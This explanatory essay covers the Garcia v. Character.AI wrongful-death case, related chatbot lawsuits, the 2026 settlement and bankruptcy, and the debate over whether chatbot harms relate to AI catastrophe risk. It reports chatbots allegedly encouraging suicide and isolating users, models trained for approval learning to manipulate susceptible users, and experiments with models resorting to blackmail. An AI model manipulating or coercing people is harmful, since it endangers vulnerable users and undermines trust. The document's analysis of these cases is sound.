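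Some of the other claims looked less secure. The negligence per se count survived because neither side had properly argued whether a text conversation can amount to simulated sexual activity under the Florida statute. On deceptive practices, Conway noticed that Garcia had never specifically alleged that her son believed the therapist characters held licences, so that claim depended on the allegation that he thought the characters were real. A jury that accepted Roose's account would have rejected it. The failure-to-warn claim was stronger, because Conway knew of no authority that required Garcia to show, as the defendants wanted, that she habitually monitored her son's technology or read warnings.

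### How Google stayed in the case

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Conway kept it in on two theories.

The first treats Google as a component maker. A supplier is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it played a substantial role in building the part into a finished product and doing so made the product defective. Conway said Character.AI's use of technology similar to LaMDA, the successor to Meena, would not be enough, because Google had made that technology public. But Garcia also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property to the app and provided specialised computing that the product could not have existed without.

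The second theory, aiding and abetting, requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia cited Google's internal research on the dangers of LaMDA as evidence of knowledge, and again cited Google's computing services as evidence of help. In 2023 the Supreme Court had refused to hold Twitter liable for the terrorist group ISIS's use of its site, but Twitter's service was open to everybody, whereas Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character.AI's needs.

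Goldman doubted that either theory would look as strong once Google could present evidence. He suggested that Google or Character.AI might have fixed the problems found in 2021, in which case Google did not know it was helping to distribute a defective product. That seems the weakest point in Garcia's case against Google, because knowing that its own unreleased model had risks does not mean Google knew two years later that another company's app was defective. Goldman also feared that companies would stop letting outsiders build on their models if they might be strictly liable for the results. Conway's reasoning does not go quite that far, since it depended on Google's alleged role in the integration, but an ordinary supplier could not be sure of avoiding liability under it.

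Garcia dropped Alphabet from the case at the April hearing, but the founders remained defendants for the time being. She conceded that a Florida court would not ordinarily have jurisdiction over them, but argued that the company had been little more than an extension of the two men. Conway gave her 90 days to look for evidence of that before the founders could renew their objection to jurisdiction.

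### More lawsuits and the end of open-ended chat for minors

In December 2024, before the order, two Texas families sued Character.AI and Google. One alleged that after a 17-year-old complained about limits on his screen time, a chatbot expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. The other said the app had exposed a young girl to sexual content. Unlike Setzer, both children were alive and could testify about what the conversations had meant to them.

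*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, extended the argument beyond companion chatbots to ChatGPT, a general assistant. Matthew and Maria Raine alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged and assisted the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had first used it for schoolwork. OpenAI both built and ran ChatGPT, so there was no separate supplier to argue over. No user had invented a character for it, which makes the contrary argument about Section 230 even weaker. JURIST reported that, by OpenAI's own figures, about 1.2 million of its 800 million users, or roughly one in 670, discussed suicide with ChatGPT each week. The figures don't show how many came to harm.

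In September 2025 three more families sued Character.AI and Google, in cases involving girls aged 12 to 14. Nolan's *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (2025) reported the company's announcement on 29 October that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and introduce a new age-checking system. Child-safety advocates praised the decision. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about how the company would verify ages. The Kentucky Attorney General later objected that minors could still use other features, including Stories, in which they set up scenarios, some romantic or explicit, between characters.

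The change came close to what Garcia had listed a year earlier as a safer design. At trial, federal rules of evidence would generally have barred her from using it to prove that the earlier product was defective, because companies might hesitate to make safety improvements that could be used against them. She could have used it to show that the change was feasible, if the company had disputed that.

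### The settlement

On 7 January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia. According to JURIST, the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. The companies also agreed to settle related suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. MEXC's *Google and Character.AI move toward resolving character ai lawsuits over teen deaths*, a news item on a cryptocurrency exchange's site, describes an agreement "in principle" whose terms the court papers did not disclose. Those papers therefore do not show how much the companies paid or how they divided the cost.

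The parties settled in 2026, but *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, October 2026) dates the settlement to "last year". Dupré's November follow-up, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, gives the correct year.

A settlement is a contract, and companies settle for many reasons besides expecting to lose. This one left no precedent on causation because no judge or jury had decided whether the chatbot contributed to the death, and Conway had only assumed that it did. Other plaintiffs can still cite her order, but a federal trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and her ruling on speech was provisional. A trial would at least have let lawyers examine the logs and cross-examine the therapist and the company's engineers.

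### Kentucky and the bankruptcy

Kentucky sued Character.AI under the state's consumer protection law in the same month as the settlement. Under such a law, a state can challenge how a company treats children in general without proving that a chatbot caused a particular child's death. Kentucky's complaint also made public figures from the company's records. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), which draws on the court docket, reports that other states later cited Kentucky as the source for a count of more than 21.6 million US accounts.

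Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts or sells itself under a judge's supervision. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the company's explanation, which cited high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The lawsuits were only part of the trouble. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put its debts at more than $50 million.

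Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed in November with backing from the investment firm Octave Advisors, won the auction for the app. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at over $32 million, and The News International reports that $24.7 million of that is cash. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. Neither sale is final, and the court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

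The attorneys general of 42 states objected, largely because of the chat histories. By their count, 2.1 million of the accounts belonged to minors. Character.AI has since said that no under-18 accounts or associated data will go to the buyer. But the company can exclude only the accounts it knows belong to minors, so the account of a child who gave a false age and was never caught could still be transferred.

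When a company files for bankruptcy, injury lawsuits against it normally stop, and the people suing must seek payment alongside its other creditors. Lenders with collateral are paid first, then certain priority debts such as some wages and taxes. People with injury claims usually fall into neither group and share what remains, though insurance may cover some claims separately. State regulators can generally continue enforcement cases, but they generally have to collect money penalties through the bankruptcy.

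The sale makes it harder for injured users to recover money. In *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows. Users injured before the sale would then ordinarily have to seek payment from the proceeds, not from the new owner. Even if Disney pays its whole bid in cash, the two sales would raise $44.7 million before bankruptcy costs, which is less than the reported debts. Families who settled in January may also be affected if the company still owed them money when it filed for bankruptcy.

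The halt does not normally protect a company's co-defendants, so the theories that kept Google in Garcia's case now matter more to anyone with a similar claim. Google also faces a suit over its own chatbot. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reported in November on allegations that Gemini had helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide. Google built and runs Gemini, so it cannot argue in that suit that it merely supplied another company.

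## Whether the case belonged with fears of AI catastrophe

On 29 September 2024, about three weeks before Garcia sued, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. The bill would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to guard against it helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction or carry out a major cyberattack, and to be able to shut it down. It addressed harms on a far larger scale than the death of one teenager. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and ignored whether anyone was using them in risky settings. A role-play app popular with teenagers is a good example of such a setting, though he vetoed the bill before the public had heard of Setzer.

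Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries a great deal about AI catastrophe and had supported SB 1047, treated the case as a separate matter. In the newsletter that analysed Setzer's chats, he gave the death its own section, well away from the regular one headed "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone". He expected political consequences, writing that cases like this horrify people and that "many draconian laws have arisen from similar incidents".

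Elsewhere in the same issue he answered a popular argument that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, had done little damage, so people should stop worrying about its successors. He agreed that GPT-4's record was a reason to worry somewhat less about what he calls mundane harms. But he thought it was poor evidence about extinction, because GPT-4 had never been capable enough to cause it. He was not writing about Character.AI there, but the same reasoning suggests that one terrible death is weak evidence that AI will kill everyone. He never cited Setzer's death as evidence of that.

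A week later, in *AI #88*, he attacked a draft Texas bill that imposed requirements on "high-risk" uses of AI, much as EU law does. He expected it to destroy many of AI's benefits and, if anything, make the important dangers worse. Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, took nearly the opposite view at about the same time. He argued that Setzer's death should prompt lawmakers to reconsider which systems count as high-risk.

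The version that Texas enacted in 2025 was much narrower. Among other things, it forbids developing an AI system with the intent of encouraging suicide. That would have been little help to Garcia, because her lawyers did not claim that Character.AI wanted its users to die.

### Where commentators placed the case

The surviving posts on X from that week are mostly about parents, guns and loneliness. People argued about the link to AI catastrophe in newsletters, podcasts and interviews, many of them without mentioning Setzer.

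Some critics think that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people whom AI has already hurt. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors objected that an open letter calling for a pause in AI development dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored present harms. Garcia's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) refers to Gebru, without naming her, as a researcher who said Google had fired her over a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA.

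Garcia's lawyer Meetali Jain came closest to applying the objection to this case. On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast in November 2024, she said the public conversation about AI had been "highly theoretical" and that her organisation had been waiting for a concrete case. She did not say the theoretical worries were wrong. Those worries also did not prevent her client from getting attention, since the lawsuit helped bring about a Senate hearing and a state law within a year of its filing. Less dramatic injuries get less attention, though The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that by July 2026 around 250 people had contacted Jain's organisation about harms they attributed to chatbots, including lost sleep and delusions.

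Mowshowitz's view that the two kinds of harm are mostly unrelated suggests separate laws, such as age checks to protect lonely 14-year-olds and tests of whether a model can help build a weapon, since neither measure addresses the other harm. But the harms can share a cause. The complaint alleged that Shazeer and De Freitas's sole goal was to build, "at any cost", artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. It quoted Shazeer as wanting to "maximally accelerate" the technology. Until about July 2024, the company promised on its website to "empower everyone" with AGI. People who fear catastrophe complain about the same hurry, so a law that slowed releases or protected whistleblowers could help with both problems.

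Others think the fears are exaggerated, although they rarely mean both fears. A week after news of the suit broke, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng argued in The Batch (2024) that some companies and scientists stir up fear of extinction because it brings them attention, investors or rules that burden their competitors. He didn't mention Setzer. He accepted that AI has harmful applications and wanted the law to restrict those rather than the underlying technology. That position would allow quite strict rules for companion chatbots.

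None of the commentators who did discuss Setzer mentioned extinction. Freethink called the reaction to his death a moral panic, and Techdirt's *Human Problems* argued that blaming technology for it hides the social conditions behind suicide. Ambrose's (2026) report for a Washington think tank, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warned against moral panic over "chatbots and AI" together, but still favoured parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

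### Whether anyone meant the chatbots to behave this way

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligent AI, argued in a Guardian interview in September 2025 that today's harms are early evidence that developers cannot control what they build. His example, reported in *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots* (Milmo, 2025), involved ChatGPT and Adam Raine, not Setzer. He said OpenAI had never intended its model to treat a teenager as it had allegedly treated Raine. In his view, companies train models to be helpful but get behaviour they did not ask for and cannot reliably remove. If they build far more capable systems by the same methods, he expects the unwanted behaviour to kill everyone.

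Garcia made nearly the opposite accusation. Her complaint begins by alleging that AI developers "intentionally design" chatbots with human qualities to blur fiction and reality. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a Senate subcommittee that the companies "knew exactly what they were doing". If she is right, Character.AI had plenty of control over its product and used it badly. Courts and regulators know how to deal with that, and it is hardly evidence that nobody could control a superintelligence. If Soares's account applies instead, even a well-meaning company could not promise that its chatbot would behave well, and a law that punished only bad intentions would not address the problem.

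The gap between the case and fears of AI catastrophe was smaller in court. Law360 quoted a March 2025 filing in which Garcia's lawyers argued that the defendants either knew how their chatbot would behave or would have known if they had been reasonably careful. That claim does not require the defendants to have intended the harm or predicted when it would happen. Camille Carlton, policy director at the Center for Humane Technology, said that both Character.AI founders had co-written a paper at Google that discussed the dangers of treating AI as human.

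People at the company chose app features such as the typing dots, but no employee wrote the message in which, by Jain's account, Daenerys asked Setzer to promise that he would not be attracted to any woman in his own world. On the podcast, Tristan Harris described the AI as "autonomously discovering strategies" to cut users off from other people. Later in the episode, Carlton said that the company had intentionally used human-like design to keep Setzer online longer.

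They could both be right, but Harris went beyond the evidence. Jealous lovers are common in romantic fiction, and the chats reminded Freethink's writer of Harlequin romances. A model that predicts text will produce a jealous lover without any strategy. Harris would have needed to show that training had rewarded the jealousy because it kept people talking.

Training can make a chatbot behave in harmful ways its developer did not intend. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model too agreeable. The company had used methods that steered the model towards replies that users gave a thumbs-up. According to The Post Millennial's *AI chatbots may prioritize engagement over user safety says researchers*, which relied on a Washington Post report, the update encouraged anger and impulsive actions in ways OpenAI had not intended.

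Micah Carroll of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues had produced a starker case in an experiment the year before. They trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate the most susceptible ones, even when those were only 2% of users, while behaving normally with the rest. In both cases the developers chose what to reward but not how the model earned it. A system tuned for engagement could therefore fit both Garcia's account and Soares's.

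Nobody has shown publicly that Character.AI trained its model by rewarding the longest conversations. The complaint describes a "closed-loop strategy" of feeding data from users' chats back into training. The Center for Humane Technology's *Racing to the Wrong Finish Line* quotes Andreessen Horowitz praising this arrangement because more conversations would make the product better. But training on conversations is different from rewarding the longest ones. Lucas Hansen of the non-profit CivAI told Axios' *AI+* (2024) that companion companies "get to optimize entire personalities", but his remark doesn't establish what Character.AI did with that opportunity. Jain admitted on the podcast that she did not know what the original model was trained on.

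Setzer's case is also weaker evidence for Soares's argument than Raine's. Carlton, who advised on both lawsuits, noted in Tech Policy Press' *Reckless Race for AI Market Share Forces Dangerous Products on Millions* that Character.AI sold entertainment, with characters meant to "feel alive", while ChatGPT is a general-purpose product. An assistant that starts with schoolwork and ends up discussing a boy's suicide has strayed far from its purpose. The Daenerys character mostly stayed in character, as Character.AI built it to do.

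Both cases support the modest claim that companies release systems whose behaviour they cannot specify in detail. Neither involved a model that pursued a goal of its own or resisted correction, as Soares's forecast requires. When Character.AI decided in October 2025 to stop open-ended chat for minors, it could switch the feature off for the accounts it knew belonged to them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's podcast paired Jain's cases with the work of Aengus Lynch, a researcher whose controlled experiments showed AI models resorting to blackmail. It described her cases as damage done by the same technology in the real world. The technology is the same, but Lynch's experiments are much more relevant to loss of control.

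### Two laws in California

California eventually treated the subjects separately. Newsom signed SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the earlier bill. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

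Two weeks later he signed SB 243, the companion-chatbot law that Setzer's case inspired and that Garcia had campaigned for. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal talk, including referral to crisis services. They must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and remind known minors of this at least every three hours. They must take steps to keep sexually explicit material from those minors. People injured by a violation can sue. Both laws took effect on 1 January 2026.

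The crisis procedure addresses one of Garcia's main complaints, that the chatbot never told her son to talk to a human who could help. The reminders seem less useful if Roose was right that Setzer already knew Daenerys was not real.

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which Common Sense Media had sponsored. It would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging suicide. Newsom feared this would amount to a total ban. AB 1064 used the same idea of foreseeability as Garcia's lawyers, and it would have applied whether a company intended the harm or merely failed to prevent it.

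Some groups worked on both subjects, including Encode, a youth-led campaign group that co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53. Common Sense Media focused mainly on children's safety. Garcia's campaign was mostly about product safety and legal responsibility. In February 2025 she told her story to European policymakers in Brussels, at the invitation of AI experts there. The Center for Humane Technology, which supported her on the trip, wrote that a Belgian family had been through the same tragedy two years earlier.

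### Congress and the state laws

Congress could override both California laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated an exemption for child-safety laws, then decided it was too weak and abandoned the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban, which both child-safety advocates and people worried about AI catastrophe had opposed.

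In her testimony that September, Garcia asked Congress to protect the state liability and consumer laws that her case relied on. She also asked for safety testing, age checks and a ban on romantic chatbot output for children, and wanted companies to stop using trade secrecy to keep children's data from their parents. She said that her lawyers had read her son's final messages but she had not, because Character.AI had claimed them as trade secrets.

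Josh Hawley, who chaired that hearing, introduced the GUARD Act with Richard Blumenthal in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors, require age verification, and make it a crime to knowingly or recklessly provide a chatbot that encourages suicide or solicits sexual conduct from minors. A month earlier the same two senators had proposed federal testing of advanced AI for dangers including loss of control, so they evidently saw no need to choose between addressing chatbot harms and addressing catastrophic risks.

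President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation that would override them but spare child-safety laws. Such a bill would probably leave in place SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, and could remove SB 53, the state's law on catastrophic AI risks. It would also give child-safety groups less reason to join others in opposing the next attempt to override state AI laws.

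State legislators continued to introduce chatbot safety bills, reaching nearly 100 by August 2026, according to Ambrose, who feared a patchwork of state laws that would complicate compliance and do little to protect children. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) described the states as filling a gap left by Congress.

John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced a chatbot bill in Congress in June. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes it as a comprehensive federal framework. Another bill, from Andy Kim and Jon Husted, would stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

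The House and Senate disagreed about how much to demand of companies. In June the House passed a package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117. It left out a duty of care, the obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, which senators considered essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) described a competing Senate measure as the main obstacle. In August a Senate committee advanced four bills covering chatbots and addictive design. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

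The duty of care then appeared in the negotiations over catastrophic risk. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a September draft that would impose this duty on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. The next day Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

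By mid-November senators who wanted online safety legislation had turned to the annual defence bill. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that the Senate version included a measure by Hawley and Richard Durbin that would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms. The two had also just introduced a bill to stop companies from forcing cases about minors harmed online into private arbitration. Garcia had prepared for that tactic in her 2024 complaint, in which she disowned any user agreement her son might have accepted. Mollenkamp did not discuss the GUARD Act. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.
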